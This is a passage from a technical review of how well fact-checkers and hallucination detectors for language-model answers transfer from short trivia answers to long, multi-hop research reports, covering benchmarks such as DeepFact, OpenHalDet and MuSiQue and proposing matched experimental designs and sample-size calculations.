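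In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues combine an ordinary evidence check with a measure of recall. Their method, ICAT, splits an answer into claims, verifies each one against retrieved evidence, and matches the claims to the aspects of the topic the answer should cover. It can therefore distinguish an accurate but narrow answer from one that covers every aspect inaccurately.

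Checking an answer against a flat list of facts has the same weakness as checking it claim by claim, because the answer can mention every item without connecting them correctly. Some newer benchmarks therefore use graphs. The graph in *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) contains pieces of evidence and the intermediate claims that rest on them. A program records which pieces of evidence the report cites and which it ignores. A separate score measures whether the cited evidence supports the intermediate claims. *DRBench Pro* turns links between items in a tree of knowledge into scoring criteria, which a language-model judge applies to the report.

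A recall score also needs testing. A developer can delete an important finding from a report and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the score isn't measuring completeness.

An answer to a disputed question can mislead by leaving out one side, even if sources support every claim it makes. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research systems, found that both often gave one-sided, highly confident answers to debate questions. The deep research systems were less overconfident but still very one-sided. Many statements also lacked support in the sources the systems listed. Checking each claim could catch those statements, but fixing them all would not add the missing side of the debate.

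### Misleading answers and what readers infer

Each remedy so far deals with one kind of error, such as the order of events or the identity of a person. Perhaps no test of support could cover them all, because whether an answer misleads depends on what its reader concludes, and such a test compares only the answer with the evidence. A film buff who reads that Richard Kiel played Jaws will think of the Bond villain, but someone who has seen neither the Bond films nor *Jaws* may wrongly think he played the shark. The test would give the same result for both readers because the answer and the evidence are the same.

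*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a set of true statements establishes from what a reader accepts after seeing them. A verifier needs to know something about the reader to assess what the reader accepts, but not to assess what the statements establish.

The objection is right that whether a text misleads generally depends on the reader, but some relations between claims don't. The example about Dick Richards contains an error in one of these relations. The producers dropped him before filming began, and the mechanical sharks broke down during filming. A cause can't come after its effect, so a program that extracted these two facts could reject the word "because" without knowing anything else about the film.

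A program can similarly check arithmetic. If an answer says that *Jaws* came out in 1975 and held the box-office record for seven years, until *Star Wars* took it in 1977, the program can subtract the dates and find that the record lasted at most two years.

Neither test is enough to show that an answer is right. An event can come before another without causing it. If the answer had said that *Jaws* held the record for seven years, until *E.T.* came out in 1982, the subtraction would be correct but the claim would be false.

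A program also needs precise claims before it can apply such tests. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that decontextualisation resolves references but leaves other things open, including the period, population and measure that a claim refers to. "*Jaws* became the highest-grossing film in history" is true of unadjusted ticket sales, but *Gone with the Wind* stays ahead when sales are adjusted for inflation. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using formal systems for reasoning about time and numbers to write claims precisely. None of the 121 works they reviewed formally specifies how to turn a statement into a checkable claim.

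The relations that are easiest to check may also not be the ones that go wrong most often. *ProCARE* (2026) describes a system that automates medical studies based on routine health data. The system downgraded claims in its reports mainly because their wording went beyond the analysis, and less often because their arithmetic was inconsistent. Some claims used causal language although the analysis was only descriptive, and others drew conclusions about a subgroup of patients without enough support. The system rewrites such claims as limitations or removes them. This suggests that checking what kind of study produced the evidence can catch some causal errors, even if it can't establish the cause.

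Language-model judges can look for a wider range of faults, but they often disagree. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a method for evaluating deep research systems, two judges applied ten rules about flawed arguments, including unclear timing, missing steps in an inference and overstated causes. They agreed poorly on individual questions, with a kappa of at most 0.29. One judge flagged 32.9% of cases for key calculations that a reader couldn't check, and the other flagged 13.0%.

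The judges agreed better about which systems had more of some flaws. For conclusions that went further than their support, the correlation between the judges' results for each system was 0.91. The judges may therefore be useful for comparing systems on that flaw, even though a single flag on one report means little. Zhao, Huan and colleagues also found, in *ReportLogic*, a benchmark for the logic of research reports, that wordiness can sway language-model judges.

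A check could also extract the claims a reader is likely to infer and verify them like any others. From "Spielberg directed *Jaws*, but *Jaws 2* made money", a model might extract the implied claim that *Jaws* didn't make money, which a search would refute. D-FActScore already does something like this when it estimates which facts a reader would assign to the same person. The result depends on how well the model predicts readers' inferences. Listing too few would let misleading answers pass, while listing too many would penalize answers for conclusions nobody would draw.

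## What direct tests of transfer have found

Suppose a check gives the right verdict on 90% of trivia answers but only 75% of the claims in research reports. The check may transfer badly, or research reports may be hard for any check. To find out which, a researcher has to compare it with a check developed on research reports, running both on the same reports. If the second check also gets 75%, developing the first on trivia did not make it less accurate on reports.

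Most studies close to this design test detectors that use a model's internal state and retrieve no evidence. These studies are still useful because they can show how much a detector's performance depends on the kind of answer it was trained on.

### General-purpose checkers on research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this kind for checks that retrieve evidence. They labelled claims from deep research reports and used them to compare existing checkers with their own, DeepFact-Eval.

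PhD students who had published in one of five fields, including control theory and public health, each wrote six questions about their own area. Three deep research systems answered the questions with reports, and each student picked three reports to check, one from each system. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important or risky. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, and the researchers kept another 323 claims from five computer science reports for validation.

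Each claim in this set is a whole sentence, read in the context of its report, and counts as supported only if every part of it is supported. Like Seo and colleagues, the researchers merge "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into one label, so failing to find evidence for a true claim counts as an error.

Two of the existing checkers are SAFE (2024) and VeriScore. Factcheck-GPT also splits text into claims and judges them against search results, while FIRE keeps searching until it is confident of a verdict. GPT-Researcher is a program for writing research reports, which Huang and colleagues adapted to check claims. All the checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1:

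| Checker | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63.0% | 77% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 48.8% | 61% |
| SAFE (2024) | 55.9% | 59.4% | 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 41.7% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1.1% | 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 11.8% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, assuming that 61% of the claims are supported, the share that most of the published scores imply.

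All four existing fact-checkers are less accurate than a checker that accepted every claim, which would be right about 60% of the time. They do catch errors. SAFE (2024) catches about as many wrong claims as DeepFact-Eval, but it also flags 59% of the correct ones, compared with 12% for DeepFact-Eval. By SAFE's verdicts, the evidence supports about a third of the claims in these reports, compared with about 60% according to the labels.

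Huang and colleagues blame the search results. The evidence for a specialist claim is often spread through a paper, so a checker that reads only short extracts finds nothing decisive and labels the claim "unsupported". GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake, accepting claims when it finds pages on roughly the right topic.

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, then writes several search queries and summarises the documents it finds. It rechecks each document for specific details the summaries left out, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. This costs about $1.16 per claim, or $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

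Some of SAFE's false alarms may come from splitting sentences into claims rather than from searching for evidence. If one rejected claim is enough to reject a sentence and errors are independent, wrongly rejecting 20% of true claims would reject 59% of true four-claim sentences, which happens to be SAFE's false alarm rate here. DeepFact-Eval judges each sentence as a whole, so its errors don't add up this way.

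The 27.5-point gap between the two checkers is strong evidence that SAFE (2024) is a poor choice for these reports, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy SAFE (2024) lost, because Huang and colleagues didn't also run it on simpler claims. SAFE (2024) was built for long answers, so the main change here is the kind of claim. It had matched 81.8% of the human verdicts on support in Fan and colleagues' test, but those claims came with citations, which may have made the right paper much easier to find.

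Huang and colleagues tested their checker, DeepFact-Eval, in the other direction, from complex claims to simpler ones. It agreed with the labels on 84.6% of claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, which comes from language models' answers to general questions. These figures are close to its 83.4% on the reports, so it seems to lose little accuracy on material it wasn't designed for.

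Reviewers then examined the cases where the checker and the label disagreed, and judged many of the labels to be wrong. This raised the checker's estimated accuracy to 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. On a third set, ExpertQA, the reviewers also often sided with the checker, but the set doesn't include the reasons for its original labels, so it was harder to say which was right. Reviewing only disagreements can only raise a checker's score, because nobody looks at the claims on which the checker and the label are both wrong. The true figures probably lie between the original and revised estimates.

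### Specialists who missed planted errors

All the scores on the reports depend on labels from specialists, and Huang and colleagues found that specialists working alone were not very good at labeling claims. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers in the test set. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported.

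The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. If the specialists judged all 23 supported claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors. They had picked the reports they felt most able to check, reported high confidence in their verdicts, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The result comes from only about five people, though, since there were 15 reports and three per person.

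The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is called audit-then-score, and it treats the labels as provisional:

1. A checker judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning behind the current label, and changes the label if the new case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

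The specialists served as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger checker:

| Round | Checker that challenged the labels | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

When SmolAgents disagreed with them, the specialists usually settled on the right answer instead of simply deferring. In the paper's breakdown of decisions, which matches the first audit round, the specialists had initially got 56 hidden claims wrong. SmolAgents was right about 40 of these, and the specialists changed their minds on 32 of the 40. Both were wrong about the other 16, so there was no disagreement to prompt a correction. SmolAgents was wrong about 23 hidden claims that the specialists had got right, and it misled them on only four.

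The three audits together took about a third of the specialists' time, and the first round of unaided labelling took the rest. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing only a quarter of the disagreements in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 76.2%. Auditing three-quarters of them gave 89.5%, nearly as good as auditing them all.

DeepFact-Eval proposed the label changes in two of the three rounds and then scored highest against those labels. The specialists may have accepted some persuasive but wrong arguments, and each of those errors would raise its score. The hidden claims partly address this concern, because their answers don't depend on the audits and no other checker did better on them.

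A rough calculation suggests that this bias can't explain the whole gap. If 9% of the labels on the other 478 claims are still wrong, as on the planted ones, that is about 43 labels. In the worst case, every one of them marks DeepFact-Eval right and SAFE (2024) wrong when the reverse is true. Correcting them would shrink the gap from 27.5 points to about 14. The ordinary claims could well have a higher rate of wrong labels than the planted ones, though, since nobody designed them to have a clear answer.

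Huang and colleagues plan to keep revising the benchmark's labels, so a score means little without the version number. They intend to use mostly AI agents as auditors and to bring specialists back once changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

### Detectors trained on short answers and tested on long ones

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They tested transfer from short answers to long ones and from long to short, changing only the training data. Their detectors estimate the chance that each token a language model writes belongs to a made-up name, date, citation or similar detail. They do this without retrieving evidence, using numbers the model computes internally as it writes the token.

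The simplest version is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of internal numbers for the token, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest p among its tokens. Because the probe reads numbers that the model computes anyway, it costs almost nothing to run and can raise a flag while the answer is still being written.

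The researchers used web search only to make the labels. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and other details in each long answer, searched for evidence on each one, and marked it as supported or not. The researchers then trained the probes on these labels.

Obeso and colleagues trained one group of probes on short answers to TriviaQA and another on long answers to LongFact, with both groups reading the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the others on short answers, but the probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones. That larger gap persisted as the researchers added training data. It means that the probes trained on short answers misranked about ten more of every 100 pairs of a true and a false detail.

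Probes trained on short answers did not work as well on long answers, so developers may still need to check long answers detail by detail to get training data. This is disappointing for them because short answers are far cheaper to label.

A separate experiment tested semantic entropy, a method that researchers developed on short answers and that needs no training. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

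entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the probability in each group. If the model answers "Steven Spielberg" every time, the entropy is 0. If it gives a different director each time, the entropy is high and the answer is suspect. Obeso and colleagues adapted the method to long answers and compared it with linear probes that had trained on a mixture of long and short ones. The table gives AUC:

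| Method | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long, medical) | MATH (worked solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

On the smaller model, semantic entropy is about as good as the probe on trivia and much worse on long answers. A likely reason is that long answers can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a model asked twice for a paragraph about *Jaws* might mention John Williams the first time and Peter Benchley the second. Training data can't explain the gap, because semantic entropy doesn't use any.

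The probes also do worse on long answers than on short ones, even when their training includes both. The 0.10 loss from training on the wrong kind is in addition to this gap. Obeso and colleagues also built stronger probes that slightly adjust the model's weights. At a 10% false alarm rate, the stronger probe on the 8B model caught 91% of wrong answers on TriviaQA but only 68% of false details on LongFact.

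The mathematics results are surprisingly good, given that the probes were trained on names and dates, not worked solutions. This suggests that they detect something more general than invented details, perhaps the model's uncertainty. But semantic entropy does just as well on the smaller model, so the probes have no advantage there. The test also gives each solution a single score, the highest of any token in it, and checks that score only against whether the solution is correct, so it doesn't show whether the probe can find the faulty step. A longer solution has more chances of producing a high score, so if wrong solutions tend to be longer, length alone would improve the probe's results.

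### Detectors that learn the dataset

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including questions, summaries, mathematics and code. None of the detectors retrieves evidence. GPT-4o mini labelled each response by comparing it with reference answers. The trained detectors learned from each dataset separately, so their results show whether a method that works on one task can work on another after retraining. They don't measure transfer without retraining.

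The datasets include single-fact questions and multi-hop ones. TriviaQA asks for facts from memory, SQuAD supplies a passage that may contain the answer, and HotpotQA supplies several passages that the model has to combine. These are the AUC scores, multiplied by 100, of four detectors on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | TriviaQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (no training) | 92.0 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
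| Perplexity (no training) | 91.0 | 75.6 | 64.3 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 91.7 | 88.7 | 71.7 |
| PRISM (trained) | 91.3 | 90.2 | 79.9 |

SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several answers to the same question, and perplexity measures how improbable the model's words are, according to its own probabilities. SAPLMA and PRISM read the model's internal state. All four perform almost equally well on TriviaQA, so a developer who tested only on trivia would have no reason to prefer one to another.

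For the untrained methods, more than half of the drop between TriviaQA and HotpotQA already appears on SQuAD, where the model answers from a single passage and doesn't have to combine several. The trained methods handle a single passage well but lose 10 to 17 points on HotpotQA. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 14B, the same two detectors also score 3 to 30 points lower on HotpotQA than on SQuAD. Results for a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, are hard to use because its HotpotQA scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test contained very few responses of at least one kind.

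SAPLMA and PRISM were trained on HotpotQA itself, so a mismatch between training and test data can't explain their lower scores there. Multi-hop answers seem to be harder for them to judge, although HotpotQA also differs from SQuAD in other ways, such as the amount of text the model has to read.

In a harsher test, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. One dataset was RAGTruth, which contains answers to questions, summaries of news articles and descriptions of businesses, all written from supplied material. The other was SQuAD, which has short answers. Again the detectors read internal states and retrieved nothing. The table gives AUC for simple classifiers on Llama 2 7B:

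| Detector | RAGTruth to RAGTruth | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

A moderately useful detector did no better than chance when transferred in either direction. More elaborate published methods did no better. For example, SAPLMA's score fell from 0.75 to 0.55 when it was transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

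Dubanowska and colleagues also found that some of the detectors may have learned to recognize the type of task rather than errors. Llama 2 7B makes errors in 86% of its business descriptions but only about half of its other answers, and the prompts for the descriptions contain data in a distinctive format, JSON. A rule that flags every business description and passes everything else gets an AUC of 0.71 on RAGTruth, with no check of whether anything is true. ReDeEP, a leading method at the time, got 0.73. Within each of the three tasks, where the rule is no better than chance, ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

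Reliance on the prompt format can't fully explain these failures. It would make a detector fail on SQuAD, which has no such prompts, but the detectors trained on SQuAD failed too.

These results look much worse than those of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes lost little performance when moved from long answers to short ones. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on thousands of answers, with a separate label for each name or date, and looked for factually false claims. Dubanowska and colleagues gave each response a single label and looked for conflicts with the supplied text. A detector can score well on single-label responses by recognising the type of task. It has to distinguish false details from the true ones around them when each detail has its own label, which may be why Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred better.

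### Rival explanations for the gaps

The existing checkers and DeepFact-Eval all ran on GPT-4.1, so weak models don't explain the *DeepFact* result. When Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, its accuracy fell to 72.5%, which was still higher than that of any other checker on GPT-4.1. With GPT-5 it rose to 87.2%. A better model helps, but here the procedure matters more. A larger search budget didn't make up for a weaker procedure either, since it raised GPT-Researcher's cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and left its accuracy slightly lower, at 68.3%.

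The training examples seem to be a large part of the problem for small trained verifiers, since Seo and colleagues recovered some of the accuracy lost on complex claims by training on multi-hop examples. Obeso and colleagues found something similar with probes, which usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC on text from a different model, but lost 0.10 when they had been trained on a different kind of answer from the one they were tested on.

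A change of topic could produce the same gaps. The questions in TriviaQA and LongFact cover different subjects, and so do general-knowledge claims and claims about control theory. Obeso and colleagues found evidence against this explanation for their probes, which did as well on HealthBench, a medical dataset left out of training, as on LongFact. Topic is harder to rule out for *DeepFact*, because a specialist subject also changes what a search engine can find.

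Label errors are a more serious problem for Obeso and colleagues' comparison. A person independently labeled 50 of the details and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 known errors into passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. That test gave the 80.6% sensitivity and 15.8% false alarm rate used earlier for the 40-claim answer.

Errors at that rate should limit how well any detector can score. If the labelling mistakes are random, then

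measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5),

where a is the share of details labelled false that are really true, and b is the share labelled true that are really false. If half of the details are really false, the audit's error rates give a = 0.16 and b = 0.19, so even a perfect detector would score only about 0.82. If a fifth are false, the limit is about 0.75. Yet the probes scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on long answers.

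This has two possible explanations. The labelling procedure may make fewer mistakes on real answers than on doctored Wikipedia passages, in which case the scores are fine. Or its mistakes may follow a pattern that the probes learned to copy. For example, a labeller that tends to reject obscure names because the search finds nothing would train a probe to flag obscure names. Probes trained on long answers would then have an unfair advantage on the long test, because the same procedure labelled their training data and the test. This could account for some of the 0.10 gap. The good results on HealthBench don't show which explanation is right if the same pattern of mistakes carried over to the medical answers.

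It is also unclear how much of any gap comes from length itself. In *DeepFact*, every checker judged sentences from the same long reports, so length can't explain why one did better than another, except that DeepFact-Eval read the whole report for context. In *OpenHalDet*, accuracy was lower on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, although both have short answers. Obeso and colleagues compared short answers with long ones, but the number and kinds of details also changed. Each TriviaQA response has one labelled detail, the answer to the question. The LongFact prompts told the model to include as many names, dates and numbers as possible, so a probe trained on trivia was tested on many kinds of detail that were not labelled in its training data.

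## How to test whether a check transfers

Most comparisons between short and long answers change several things at once. Obeso and colleagues' two sets of questions, for example, differed in length, subject and the kinds of detail they asked for. A better test would keep the facts and errors the same and change only answer length and the number of hops.

### The same fact in four kinds of answer

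A researcher could start with pairs of linked facts, such as that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in Cincinnati. Each pair yields four answers, one for each cell of the experiment:

| | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "In which city was Steven Spielberg born?" Answer: "Cincinnati" | "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" Answer: "Cincinnati" |
| Long | A paragraph on 1970s Hollywood with the sentence "Steven Spielberg was born in Cincinnati." | The same paragraph with the sentence "The director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati." |

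The researcher then makes wrong versions by replacing "Cincinnati" in all four cells. "Cleveland" would be an ordinary mistake. "Paris" is easy to catch in the single-hop cells but harder in the multi-hop ones, because a program that mistook Jeannot Szwarc for the director would find a page confirming that he was born in Paris.

The rest of the paragraph stays the same in both long cells. It should contain only verified statements, so that any flag on them is a false alarm. It should not name the director of *Jaws*, because that would give the check the answer to the first hop.

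The target sentence in this design can be understood without the sentences around it, which makes the long cells easier than real answers. Another version could use "He was born in Cincinnati" after a sentence about Spielberg. Comparing the check's accuracy on the two versions would show how much it loses to pronouns.

The researcher tunes the check's cut-off on a separate set of short single-hop answers, freezes it, and measures sensitivity and the false alarm rate in each cell. The cut-off is frozen because a user who moves a check to long answers usually has no labelled long answers to retune it on. Suppose sensitivity rises from 85% on short answers to 92% on long ones, and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 25%. The check may separate true claims from false ones as well as before but give every claim a higher suspicion score. AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, would then stay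 about the same, and a new cut-off would fix the problem. If AUC falls, the check has become worse at telling true claims from false ones.

In *Mycelium*, a review of how benchmarks measure hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) count the cut-off and the rule for combining verdicts as part of the measurement and ask researchers to report both. They also suggest converting claim verdicts into sentence verdicts when comparing methods that split text differently. In this experiment, that means recording whether the check flags the target sentence, regardless of how many claims the check splits that sentence into.

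A check developed on long multi-hop answers should go through the same four cells, to show whether those answers are hard for any check.

### Finding the part that fails

The researcher can find out which part of a check fails by replacing the parts one at a time with correct output. In one run, people write the claims and the program does the rest. In another, people supply both the claims and the documents, leaving only the verifier to make mistakes. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

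| What people supply | Accuracy, short single-hop | Accuracy, long multi-hop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Correct claims | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| Correct claims and documents | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

Here splitting would account for 4 points of the gap, retrieval for 8, and the verifier for the last 8. The short answers must also be tested with the correct documents, because those raise their score too. Comparing 82% with the short answers' original 85% would understate the verifier's share as 3 points.

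A "correct" claim in this test is one that the answer makes, whether or not it is true. If the answer gives Paris, the claim must also give Paris, even if that is wrong. People should also keep the phrase "the director of *Jaws*" in the claim. Replacing it with Spielberg's name would do half of the search and make the retrieval step look better than it is.

The supplied documents need to include some misleading ones, such as the article on *Jaws 2*. If the verifier receives only the two right pages, it can pick out the only city mentioned as a birthplace without working out who directed the film.

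The split between parts depends somewhat on the order of the runs, because good documents can make up for a vague claim. A fourth run, with correct documents but the program's own claims, would show how large this effect is.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose a check is right on 85% of short answers and the researcher wants to detect a fall to 75% on long ones. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power), with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. For independent items, the number needed in each cell is

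n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.01 = 247, or about 250 items per cell and 1,000 in all.

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% also takes 250 items per cell, but all of them must be wrong answers. Detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 10% to 20% requires about 200 correct answers per cell in addition to the wrong ones, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% requires about 680. Comparing three cells with the short single-hop cell also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. Dividing the 5% risk of such an error among the three comparisons raises the 250 items to about 330.

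Matching reduces these numbers. When the same fact appears in two cells, some facts are easy in both and some hard in both, and only those on which the check's results differ carry information about transfer. Let b be the share of facts that the check gets right in the short answer and wrong in the long one, and c the share for which the reverse holds. The number of facts needed is then

n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)².

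If b is 15% and c is 5%, accuracy still falls by 10 points, but about 150 facts are enough. If the two results for each fact were unrelated, b would be about 21% and c about 11%, and the formula would again give 247 facts.

Clustering works in the other direction. A researcher might save effort by putting ten target facts into each long answer, but the verdicts on those facts tend to be right or wrong together. With m targets per answer and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of targets is worth only

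number of targets ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, then 250 targets in 25 answers are worth about 132. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 68. The simplest remedy is to put one target in each long answer, and a language model can write the extra paragraphs cheaply. Facts from the same article can still cluster, so the researcher should also spread them over many subjects.

### Why many multi-hop questions need only one hop

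The multi-hop cells are useful only if a program has to combine facts to judge the answers. Many questions that look multi-hop don't meet this condition, as question-answering researchers found before modern language models existed.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, studied HotpotQA, where each question comes with two needed paragraphs and eight distractors. They built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from different paragraphs. It scored 67.1 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 69.8 for the best published system. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the name without knowing anything about the reserve.

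Graduate students also did nearly as well without all the evidence, scoring 82.1 on 200 questions when one of the needed paragraphs was missing and 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. The researchers then hand-sorted 100 questions that link two paragraphs through a person or thing, and found that only 27 required more than one hop. In 35, the distractors were too weak, and in 26, part of the question was redundant. Another 8 were ordinary single-hop questions, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. Questions that compare two things were harder to answer from one paragraph, and the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on many of them.

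Multi-hop test questions that can be answered from one document would hide a failure to transfer. Suppose a verifier can't combine facts. It is right 90% of the time when one document is enough, and 50% of the time, by guessing, when it needs two. If only 27% of the test items need two documents, its accuracy is 0.73 × 90% + 0.27 × 50% ≈ 79%, and a developer might conclude that it handles multi-hop answers fairly well.

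Better distractors helped only partly. When Min, Wallace and colleagues chose distractors that fooled their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.1.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) measures how much a model relies on "disconnected reasoning", which means reaching an answer without letting one needed fact guide the choice of another. For a question with two needed facts, the probe runs the model twice, removing a different fact each time, and takes the more confident answer. If that answer is right, the model didn't need to combine the facts. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that came from questions where it had to combine the facts.

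The same group then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset designed to resist shortcuts. They combined existing single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Before joining two questions, they deleted the link between them and tested whether a model could still answer the later one. In the *Jaws* example, the test question would be "In which city was [blank] born?" If the passages gave only one birthplace, a model would find it anyway, and the pair would fail the test. They also drew the distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions in the set, so that a model couldn't recognise the needed paragraphs by their style.

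A model that read one paragraph at a time scored 32.0 on the resulting dataset, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA. A strong model could score 37.8 through disconnected reasoning, compared with 68.8 on HotpotQA. Each question also has an unanswerable twin with the same wording, but the paragraph needed for one of the hops is missing. When models had to tell the twins apart to earn any credit, the single-paragraph model's score dropped to 2.3.

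Trivedi and colleagues also explain why making a chain longer doesn't prevent shortcuts. If the hops are independent and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes k hops with probability at most pᵏ. If it can guess the last answer without the earlier ones with probability r, that probability stays the same however long the chain is. With p = 0.9 and four hops, working through every hop succeeds at most 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is more successful.

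MuSiQue suits the matched experiment well because each question comes with the single-hop questions it was built from, their answers and the supporting paragraphs. But the dataset is less useful with newer models.

### Tests that remove the shortcuts

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, published in September, tested whether current models still need the evidence in multi-hop benchmarks. They took questions that a model answered correctly with all the evidence, removed the evidence for one hop at a time, and recorded how often the model could no longer answer. They call this share the behavioural necessity rate, and each question counts equally however many hops it has. As a control, they removed a similar amount of unrelated text. The figures are averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max:

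| Benchmark | Necessity rate | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, unrelated text removed | Accuracy, one hop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |

On MuSiQue, correct answers stayed correct almost three-quarters of the time when a supposedly necessary paragraph was removed. Some of the models' answers probably come from memory, since the questions are based on Wikipedia and have been public for years. FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors contain false trails to catch models that take shortcuts, but most correct answers on them also stayed correct after the removal.

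Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the people and things in each question with invented ones, spread some facts over several statements, and added complete paths to wrong answers. A rebuilt *Jaws* question might involve an invented film and director, plus a sequel by a second invented director whose birthplace also appears in the text. The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, while accuracy with all the evidence stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%. About two-thirds of the models' wrong answers were the ones the false paths were designed to lead to.

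A smaller experiment on 73 questions separates the effects of these changes and shows that invented names alone are not enough. The necessity rate rose from 23% for the original questions to 58% after the rewriting. It was 85% to 87% with either of two kinds of false path, and 91% with both.

The same method can test a verifier. The researcher gives it a true multi-hop claim with all the documents it needs, then removes one. The verdict should change from "supported" to "no evidence found". If the verifier still returns "supported", it must be relying on its memory or a shortcut. However, this doesn't prove that it failed to use the document when it was there, and Tao and colleagues give the same warning about their own rate.

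Nobody can look up an invented fact, such as an invented director, on the web. The check has to search a fixed collection instead, so the test doesn't measure how well the check searches the web. To measure that, a researcher would also need real facts, preferably recent ones that the model can't have memorised.

#### Questions that don't give away the path

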